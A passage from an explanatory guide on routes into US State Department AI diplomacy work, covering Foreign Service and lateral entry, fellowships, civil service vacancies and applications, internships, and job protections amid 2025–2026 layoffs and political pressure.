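The analyst reaches a job mainly about AI after seven years. She might do some AI work in the economic section two years earlier, especially in a country negotiating over chips or data centers. But a failed test, a slow clearance or a hiring freeze could easily add a year or more.

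Joining for the sake of a particular office would be unwise. The Special Envoy's office, which many people interested in AI would have chosen in 2023, lasted only about two and a half years. The analyst would also start work in the month President Trump's term ends, so another administration would set most of the policies the analyst would have to defend.

### Mid-career entry through LEPP

The Lateral Entry Pilot Program (LEPP) can be a much faster route to AI work. Congress required this five-year pilot, which brings in experienced professionals at mid-level instead of entry level (Federal News Network, *State Dept seeks mid-career experts to join Foreign Service*). The first round aimed to recruit 35 people (Federal Times, *State Dept seeks mid career applicants for Foreign Service*, 2024).

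That round was well suited to AI specialists. The State Department's *Lateral Entry Pilot Program (LEPP)* listed seven fields, one of which was cyberspace and emerging technologies, and named AI as relevant expertise. The others included economic statecraft, multilateral diplomacy and competition with China. Recruits joined at one of two grades:

| Highest degree | Specialized experience for FP-03 | Specialized experience for FP-02 |
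|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 10 years | 12 years |
| Master's | 8 years | 10 years |
| Doctorate | 6 years | 8 years |

FP-02 also required a foreign language and at least four years of directly supervising people, so research alone could qualify someone for FP-03 but not FP-02.

The State Department did not list the FSOT among the selection steps for that round. Candidates submitted essays, went before the evaluation panel and took the same assessment as other officers, which at the time consisted of a group exercise, a case-management task and an interview. Recruits had to complete one assignment in their area of expertise and would then bid for jobs like any other mid-level officer, so an AI specialist could expect a relevant first job, but the next one might not involve AI.

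The department reopened the program in October 2026 with different priorities. According to AFSA's *State Department’s Lateral Entry Recruitment Program Exposes the Absurdity and Waste*, it wanted people who could manage foreign assistance and respond to humanitarian disasters, and it would require applicants to pass the Foreign Service entrance exam. The statement doesn't include the grades or a full list of fields. An AI specialist should check the department's announcement for both before preparing for the exam, since the 2024 list may no longer apply.

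AFSA has long opposed lateral entry because officers normally build expertise through successive assignments and compete for promotion. It made an exception for former officers of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration dismantled. The union says the government fired 2,000 experienced USAID officers and should take them back without another exam.

The union's general objection is less convincing for AI, because an officer in the timeline above spends several years on other work before getting a technology job, and the 2025 layoffs had already removed many of the department's specialists. Even so, experience inside the department may not count for much in its current hiring. *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the people the department laid off have had little success getting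 rehired.

### The Pickering, Rangel and Payne fellowships

The Pickering, Rangel and Payne fellowships pay for graduate study in return for service as a diplomat. Payne used to prepare people for USAID. In April, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) criticized the disruption to Pickering and Rangel. On 22 October, Deputy Secretary Landau announced in *A New Chapter of American Statecraft* (2026) that the department would renew all three fellowships.

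Under the new terms, annual support for tuition rises from $24,000 to $55,000, and support for living expenses from $18,000 to $33,000. Fellows must attend an approved program in the Washington area, and the department will judge programs against its own curriculum standards. Candidates must pass the FSOT and the written part of the assessment before the department will consider them for a fellowship.

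Landau said the first groups would be small but gave no number of places or application deadline. He also mentioned technology among the subjects future diplomats might study. The fellowships make most sense for someone who already wants a generalist career and needs a master's degree, because they don't shorten the wait for AI work after joining.

### Diplomatic Technology Officers

People with a computing background may come across Foreign Service vacancies for Diplomatic Technology Officers, specialists who run the State Department's own systems. The department lists duties such as maintaining networks, managing user accounts, repairing radio equipment and protecting classified computers, and it requires applicants to be able to lift up to 70 pounds and crawl under desks.

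The Foreign Service offers a career abroad, starting with two directed tours, but the work isn't AI diplomacy. The 2026 application period closed on 30 September.

### Staffing, morale and political pressure

New officers are joining a much smaller Service. AFSA, the union, said in April 2026 that the Service had lost more than 20 percent of its workforce since January 2025. By October the union had counted about 3,500 departures, most of them from the senior ranks or the level just below, according to Raw Story's *Ex-diplomats warn of looming crisis* (2026). Current and former employees also said the department had frozen or downgraded senior positions. New officers may therefore have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from and fewer senior jobs to compete for later.

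Morale is also poor. In AFSA's 2026 survey, about 97% of respondents said morale had declined where they worked, almost the same share as the year before (Heckman 2026, *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*). The figure may overstate the discontent, because AFSA is a union that was surveying its own members during a dispute with management, and unhappy members may have been more likely to reply.

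In July 2025 the department also added "fidelity" to its criteria for tenure and promotion, a change that rewards officers for "protecting and promoting executive power". Diplomats have always had to carry out policies they disagree with, but the new criterion could discourage the frank reporting that Washington needs from its embassies. An officer who finds that a foreign ministry doesn't believe the talking points on American AI should report it, but may worry that doing so will look like a lack of commitment.

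In October 2026 the Washington Sun reported that officials had asked career diplomats seeking mid-level and senior jobs how they voted in the last three presidential elections. According to the report, only Trump voters would be eligible, and donations to Democrats would disqualify a candidate. Federal law forbids basing such decisions on political affiliation.

Much of the later coverage repeats the Sun's account. Kimmins writes that the newspaper had six current and former officials as sources, three of whom had spoken directly with officers who were asked the questions. By that description, much of the evidence is secondhand. AFSA told The Hill, a political newspaper, that it had heard of senior members being turned down after interviews with political questions. This gives the Sun's account some support but doesn't confirm that anyone asked about votes.

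The department did not directly answer the Sun's questions about voting. Its spokesperson said that fidelity was "not about partisan behavior" but about carrying out the president's foreign policy. *Rubio’s State Department Illegally Makes Voting for Trump a Promotion Requirement* (Executive Watch, 2026) adds that the department dismissed the story as resting on an "absurd premise". The Steady State (2026), a group of former national security officials, took this as a denial and on 29 October asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate.

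## Entering through the civil service, fellowships and short appointments

The civil service is the most direct way into AI diplomacy. Applicants compete for a specific job and work on its subject from the first day, without taking the FSOT or serving a consular tour. But the State Department opens few of these jobs to outsiders, and it reserved most of the 2026 vacancies described below for its own staff.

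### Grades and eligibility

The General Schedule (GS), the main civil service pay scale, has 15 grades. A GS-13 is typically an experienced officer who handles a subject with little supervision. New hires usually start at the bottom of their grade's pay range unless they negotiate a higher step before accepting.

Applicants generally need a year of work at the level of the grade below the one they're applying for. Work outside government counts if it was comparably difficult. Degrees help mainly at the lower grades. When the State Department advertised support jobs in the Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET), it accepted a doctorate in place of experience for GS-11 jobs but not for GS-12 jobs. Someone with a new PhD in machine learning therefore can't expect to qualify for a GS-13 job on the degree alone.

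Applicants must also belong to a group the department will consider. Most permanent jobs are in the competitive service, where employees gain "status" by winning a job in open competition. The department often limits a vacancy to its own employees with status, so even a civil servant at the Commerce Department normally couldn't apply.

Direct hire authority is the main exception. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, lets departments fill some jobs from public applications without veterans' preference or the usual ranking of candidates.

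### Three vacancies from 2026

In April 2026 CDP advertised for an AI policy action officer. The notice, the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Officer* (2026), was open for five days. Less than two weeks later the same office sought a specialist in biotechnology and AI, this time by direct hire. That summer ET advertised a policy job in its front office, the staff around the bureau's leaders.

| | CDP: AI policy | CDP: biotechnology and AI | ET: front office |
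|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Mainly current State staff, including tenured FSOs | US citizens | Mainly current State staff, including tenured FSOs |
| Dates | 13–17 April | 29 April–5 May | Summer |
| Grade and pay | GS-13, $121,785–$158,322 | GS-13, $121,785–$158,322 | Probably GS-14, about $143,913–$187,093 |
| Main duties | Handle incoming requests, analyze reporting, coordinate with embassies and agencies | Advise on biotechnology and its overlap with AI, develop strategies and partnerships | Develop policy on emerging threats, advise supervisors, assign work to the bureau's offices |
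| Required experience | One year at GS-12 level, in AI and technology diplomacy | One year at GS-12 level, in biotechnology policy | One year at GS-13 level, in process improvement, policy on emerging threats and special projects |
| Clearance | Top Secret | Top Secret | Top Secret, with access to compartmented intelligence |
| Deadline | 11:59 p.m. Eastern on the closing date | Same | Same |

The ET grade is inferred from the experience required, and the pay is what the State Department advertised for another GS-14 vacancy that summer.

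For the AI policy job, the State Department wanted someone who had already developed American foreign policy on AI and represented the government internationally. The vacancy was not open to outsiders, and few of them could have shown that experience anyway. The first duty listed was to receive incoming requests and make sure that information, some of it classified, was distributed and stored properly. Much of the job is therefore the same clearance and coordination work that other action officers do.

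Both CDP jobs also had a degree requirement that technical applicants might not meet. The listed subjects included international relations, economics, law and statistics, but not computer science. Someone with a computer science degree could still qualify with 12 semester hours in one of the listed subjects and 12 in statistics or quantitative methods, or with four years of suitable experience in foreign affairs.

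The biotechnology job was open to the public but wasn't really suited to a general AI specialist. The notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, lists AI among the duties, but all three kinds of required experience concern biotechnology or technology partnerships. Someone who had worked only on AI policy would probably have failed the initial screening. The full copy in Qureos' *Foreign Affairs Officer* lists one permanent vacancy with no promotion beyond GS-13, so the person hired would have to compete for another job to rise further. CDP also warned that it might choose nobody or someone from another source.

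The ET job involved less policy than its title might suggest. The State Department asked first for experience leading improvements across a bureau, such as fixing breakdowns in communication and poor-quality paperwork. The ET support jobs at GS-11 and GS-12 had even less to do with AI diplomacy, since they involved travel, scheduling and managing the flow of documents.

### How to apply

1. **Find the office.** The CDP vacancies had the title "Foreign Affairs Officer", with no mention of AI. Applicants should search for that title and read the summary for the name of the office. A saved search with email alerts is worth setting up because a vacancy may close within a week.
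2. **Check who may apply.** An outsider who applies for an internal job will be ineligible, however strong the application. Commercial job sites can hide this problem. FreshGovJobs' copy of the AI policy vacancy left out the restriction to State staff and wrongly labeled the job GS-12.
3. **Match the résumé to the specialized experience.** The department rejects résumés longer than two pages, and its reviewers don't open links. Applicants should give evidence for every required kind of experience, with months, years and weekly hours. For "developing reports on biotechnology policy options", for example, they could name a report, describe their part in it and say who used it.
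4. **Attach the documents.** Applicants who rely on a degree must include transcripts by the deadline or lose consideration. They can submit an official copy later. Those with foreign degrees must show that the degree is comparable to an American one, and current State employees must add their personnel forms.
5. **Apply early.** For the biotechnology job, CDP promised to refer applicants who met the requirements and the cutoff score in the order they applied. Applicants also had to take an online assessment. ET advised setting aside two hours for its version, and the department keeps the scores for 180 days.
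6. **Plan for the clearance.** For the two internal jobs, the department expected to send names to the hiring manager about two weeks after closing. The background check then takes an average of "at least two to six months". Applicants shouldn't resign from another job on the strength of a tentative offer.

The department may refer applicants to similar positions in other offices for up to 240 days, so one application can lead to consideration for more than one job.

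### Fewer openings for junior specialists

Before the reorganization, outsiders could enter these offices at a lower grade. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Officer* (2024) opened jobs in CDP's cybersecurity division to the public from GS-11 to GS-13, with pay from $82,764 to $153,354. An older direct-hire notice on USAJOBS covered AI security work in the arms control bureau at the same grades, and a doctorate could meet the GS-11 experience requirement. The department also used direct hire for the Special Envoy's office.

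The public CDP vacancy in April 2026 was open only at GS-13. A recent graduate could have applied for the earlier jobs but not for that one, though one vacancy doesn't establish a policy.

OPM, by contrast, set a goal in August 2026 that at least 33% of external hires across the government should be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). The State Department could help meet that goal by reopening AI jobs at GS-11, but also by hiring junior staff for unrelated work.

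### Student internships and volunteer work

Of the short routes, the State Department's paid internship has the clearest evidence of current recruitment. Interns work full-time for 10 weeks at an embassy or in Washington, and the department provides furnished housing and covers reasonable travel costs. Undergraduates with at least 60 credit hours, graduate students and people who graduated within the past two years can apply if they have a grade point average of at least 3.2. Recent military veterans can also apply and don't need a degree.

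Applications for spring and summer 2027 closed on 1 September 2026. Applicants choose up to two geographical or functional areas, so someone interested in AI should check whether CDP or ET is among the options, but can't count on a placement in either bureau.

Interns need a Secret clearance, which routinely takes 120 to 150 days, but they are due to start only two to four months after selection. Some may lose their place because the investigation isn't finished in time, especially if they have lived abroad. Internships are temporary, don't include paid leave or federal health insurance, and don't guarantee a job afterwards.

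Pathways, a separate federal program for students, can lead to a permanent job. According to the State Department's archived 2017 page *Pathways Internship Programs*, the department could convert student interns to permanent staff without further competition within 120 days of their finishing. Before accepting a Pathways job, students should ask whether that option still applies.

Unpaid student volunteers can sometimes do work closer to AI diplomacy than paid interns do. In May 2026 the international organizations bureau sought a remote volunteer for 8 to 20 hours a week. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Advisor* (2026) lists tasks that include tracking how proposals on AI and cyber issues appear across the UN system. Applications were to close after a week or once 50 people had applied. The Africa bureau capped applications at 25 for a volunteer position researching digital policy,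 according to the State Department's *AI Communications Analyst* (2026).

Outside organizations also place students in government. Go Government's *Future Leaders in Public Service Internship Program* offers 10- to 12-week internships with a stipend at federal and state agencies, and its summer options include a fellowship in international relations. Applicants may want to ask whether the State Department is taking part that year.

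### Fellowships, loans from other employers and contract jobs

These routes suit people who already have a profession. The terms below are typical. An office can use a route only if it has the money and a manager who wants the help.

| Route | Length | Pay | Who is eligible | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS science and technology policy fellowship | One year, sometimes renewable | Stipend | People with doctorates, and engineers with a master's degree and experience | No right to a job; fellows must compete for one |
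| Detail from another federal agency | Usually months to a year or so | Salary from the home agency | Current federal employees | Most return to their agency |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Up to two years, extendable to four | Home employer, the department or both | Staff of universities, national laboratories, state governments and some nonprofits | Most return to their employer |
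| Contractor job | The life of the contract | Salary from the company | Whoever meets the contract's terms, often including a clearance | Depends on renewal |
| Political appointment | At most until the administration ends, as a rule | Federal salary | People the administration chooses | Low after a change of president |

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long placed scientists in federal agencies, including the State Department. The 2025 plan closed the office of the Science and Technology Adviser, which used to help run the department's science fellowships. Applicants should therefore ask AAAS and the host bureau whether CDP or ET will take fellows before planning around a placement there.

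The Presidential Management Fellows program no longer exists. President Trump ordered its closure in February 2025. It had been one of the best routes for new graduates because it brought people with graduate degrees into agencies for two years and often led to a permanent job.

A detail to the State Department may be the easiest way for a federal employee to try the work. The employee's home agency keeps paying their salary, and the department gains knowledge it lacks, such as a Commerce specialist's understanding of export controls. Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments work similarly for academics and laboratory scientists.

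Contractors can do research, draft documents and organize meetings, but federal procurement rules allow only government employees to conduct foreign relations. A contractor may therefore prepare the American position for a negotiation but be unable to present it.

Political appointees can have far more influence over AI policy than people in other short appointments. Below the posts that need Senate confirmation, the administration can appoint aides and advisers without an open competition. Candidates usually apply through the White House personnel office, and it helps to have worked on a campaign or for a member of Congress from the president's party. Appointees are expected to defend the president's whole foreign policy.

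### Tech Force and the department's own AI systems

Several programs recruit AI specialists to build government systems rather than work on AI diplomacy. The largest is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. In May 2026, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 500 engineers had started by mid-November, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM now plans to recruit more people for particular departments.

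The State Department's Center for Analytics also hires people to develop AI and data products for internal use. One GS-14 vacancy was for a technical leader to take such products from first idea to deployment. Like the AI policy job in CDP, it was mainly for existing staff.

A permanent technical job could still help someone reach AI diplomacy, because State employees with status can apply for internal vacancies. They would also need to gain policy experience, since building software wouldn't meet the requirements of the CDP job. A two-year Tech Force appointment might not give them that status, so applicants should ask before relying on this route.

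### Job protections and layoffs

After probation, which usually lasts a year, most civil servants have strong protection against individual dismissal. A manager who wants to fire an employee for poor work or misconduct must normally give reasons and a chance to reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency.

Those protections don't stop a department from abolishing the job itself through a reduction in force (RIF). The department defines a "competitive area", the part of the organization within which employees compete to stay. Under the rules in force in 2025, it ranked people with similar jobs in that area by type of appointment, veterans' preference, length of service and performance. A high-ranked employee could sometimes take a lower-ranked colleague's job.

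The ranking only helps if some jobs in the competitive area remain. If the department defines the area as one office and then closes that office, even its longest-serving employee has nobody to displace. A wider area contains more jobs that specialists could move into, but they must qualify for them, and a quantum physicist may not qualify to run a trade portfolio.

An office that the law requires to exist can still lose staff, as CDP did in July 2025. Applicants should ask how many people work on their subject elsewhere in the department, since they might move to one of those teams if their own office closed.

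Employees normally receive at least 60 days' notice of a RIF, and some have stayed on the payroll much longer. *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in October that the department's inspector general had found the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on leave for people who received notices in 2025. Displaced employees can also get priority for vacancies if they score at least 85 and meet the other requirements. Heckman reports that laid-off staff have had little success getting rehired, which suggests that this priority helps less than it appears to.

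The administration has also weakened protection against individual dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan to move career staff who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, and OPM issued the final rule in February 2026. People in that category remain career employees but lose most of their rights to challenge a dismissal. The president decides which jobs to move.

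AI policy jobs are obvious candidates for reclassification. CDP described the biotechnology specialist's work as including "policy-determining" strategies, and federal law uses that term for jobs that can lose these protections. CDP advertised the job in the ordinary competitive service, but an applicant for a similar job should ask whether the department expects to reclassify it.

New employees also have less job security. Under an April 2025 order, they lose their jobs at the end of probation unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. Previously, they stayed unless the agency acted to remove them. A separate March 2025 order excluded the State Department from the law that gives federal employees collective bargaining rights.

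In October 2026 a federal judge awarded five months of back pay to Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, after finding that the administration had fired her unlawfully. According to Government Executive, the judge ruled that firings based only on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution violate civil service law. The ruling may help civil servants who are fired individually without the usual procedure, but it doesn't prevent the State Department from closing an office through a reduction in force (RIF).
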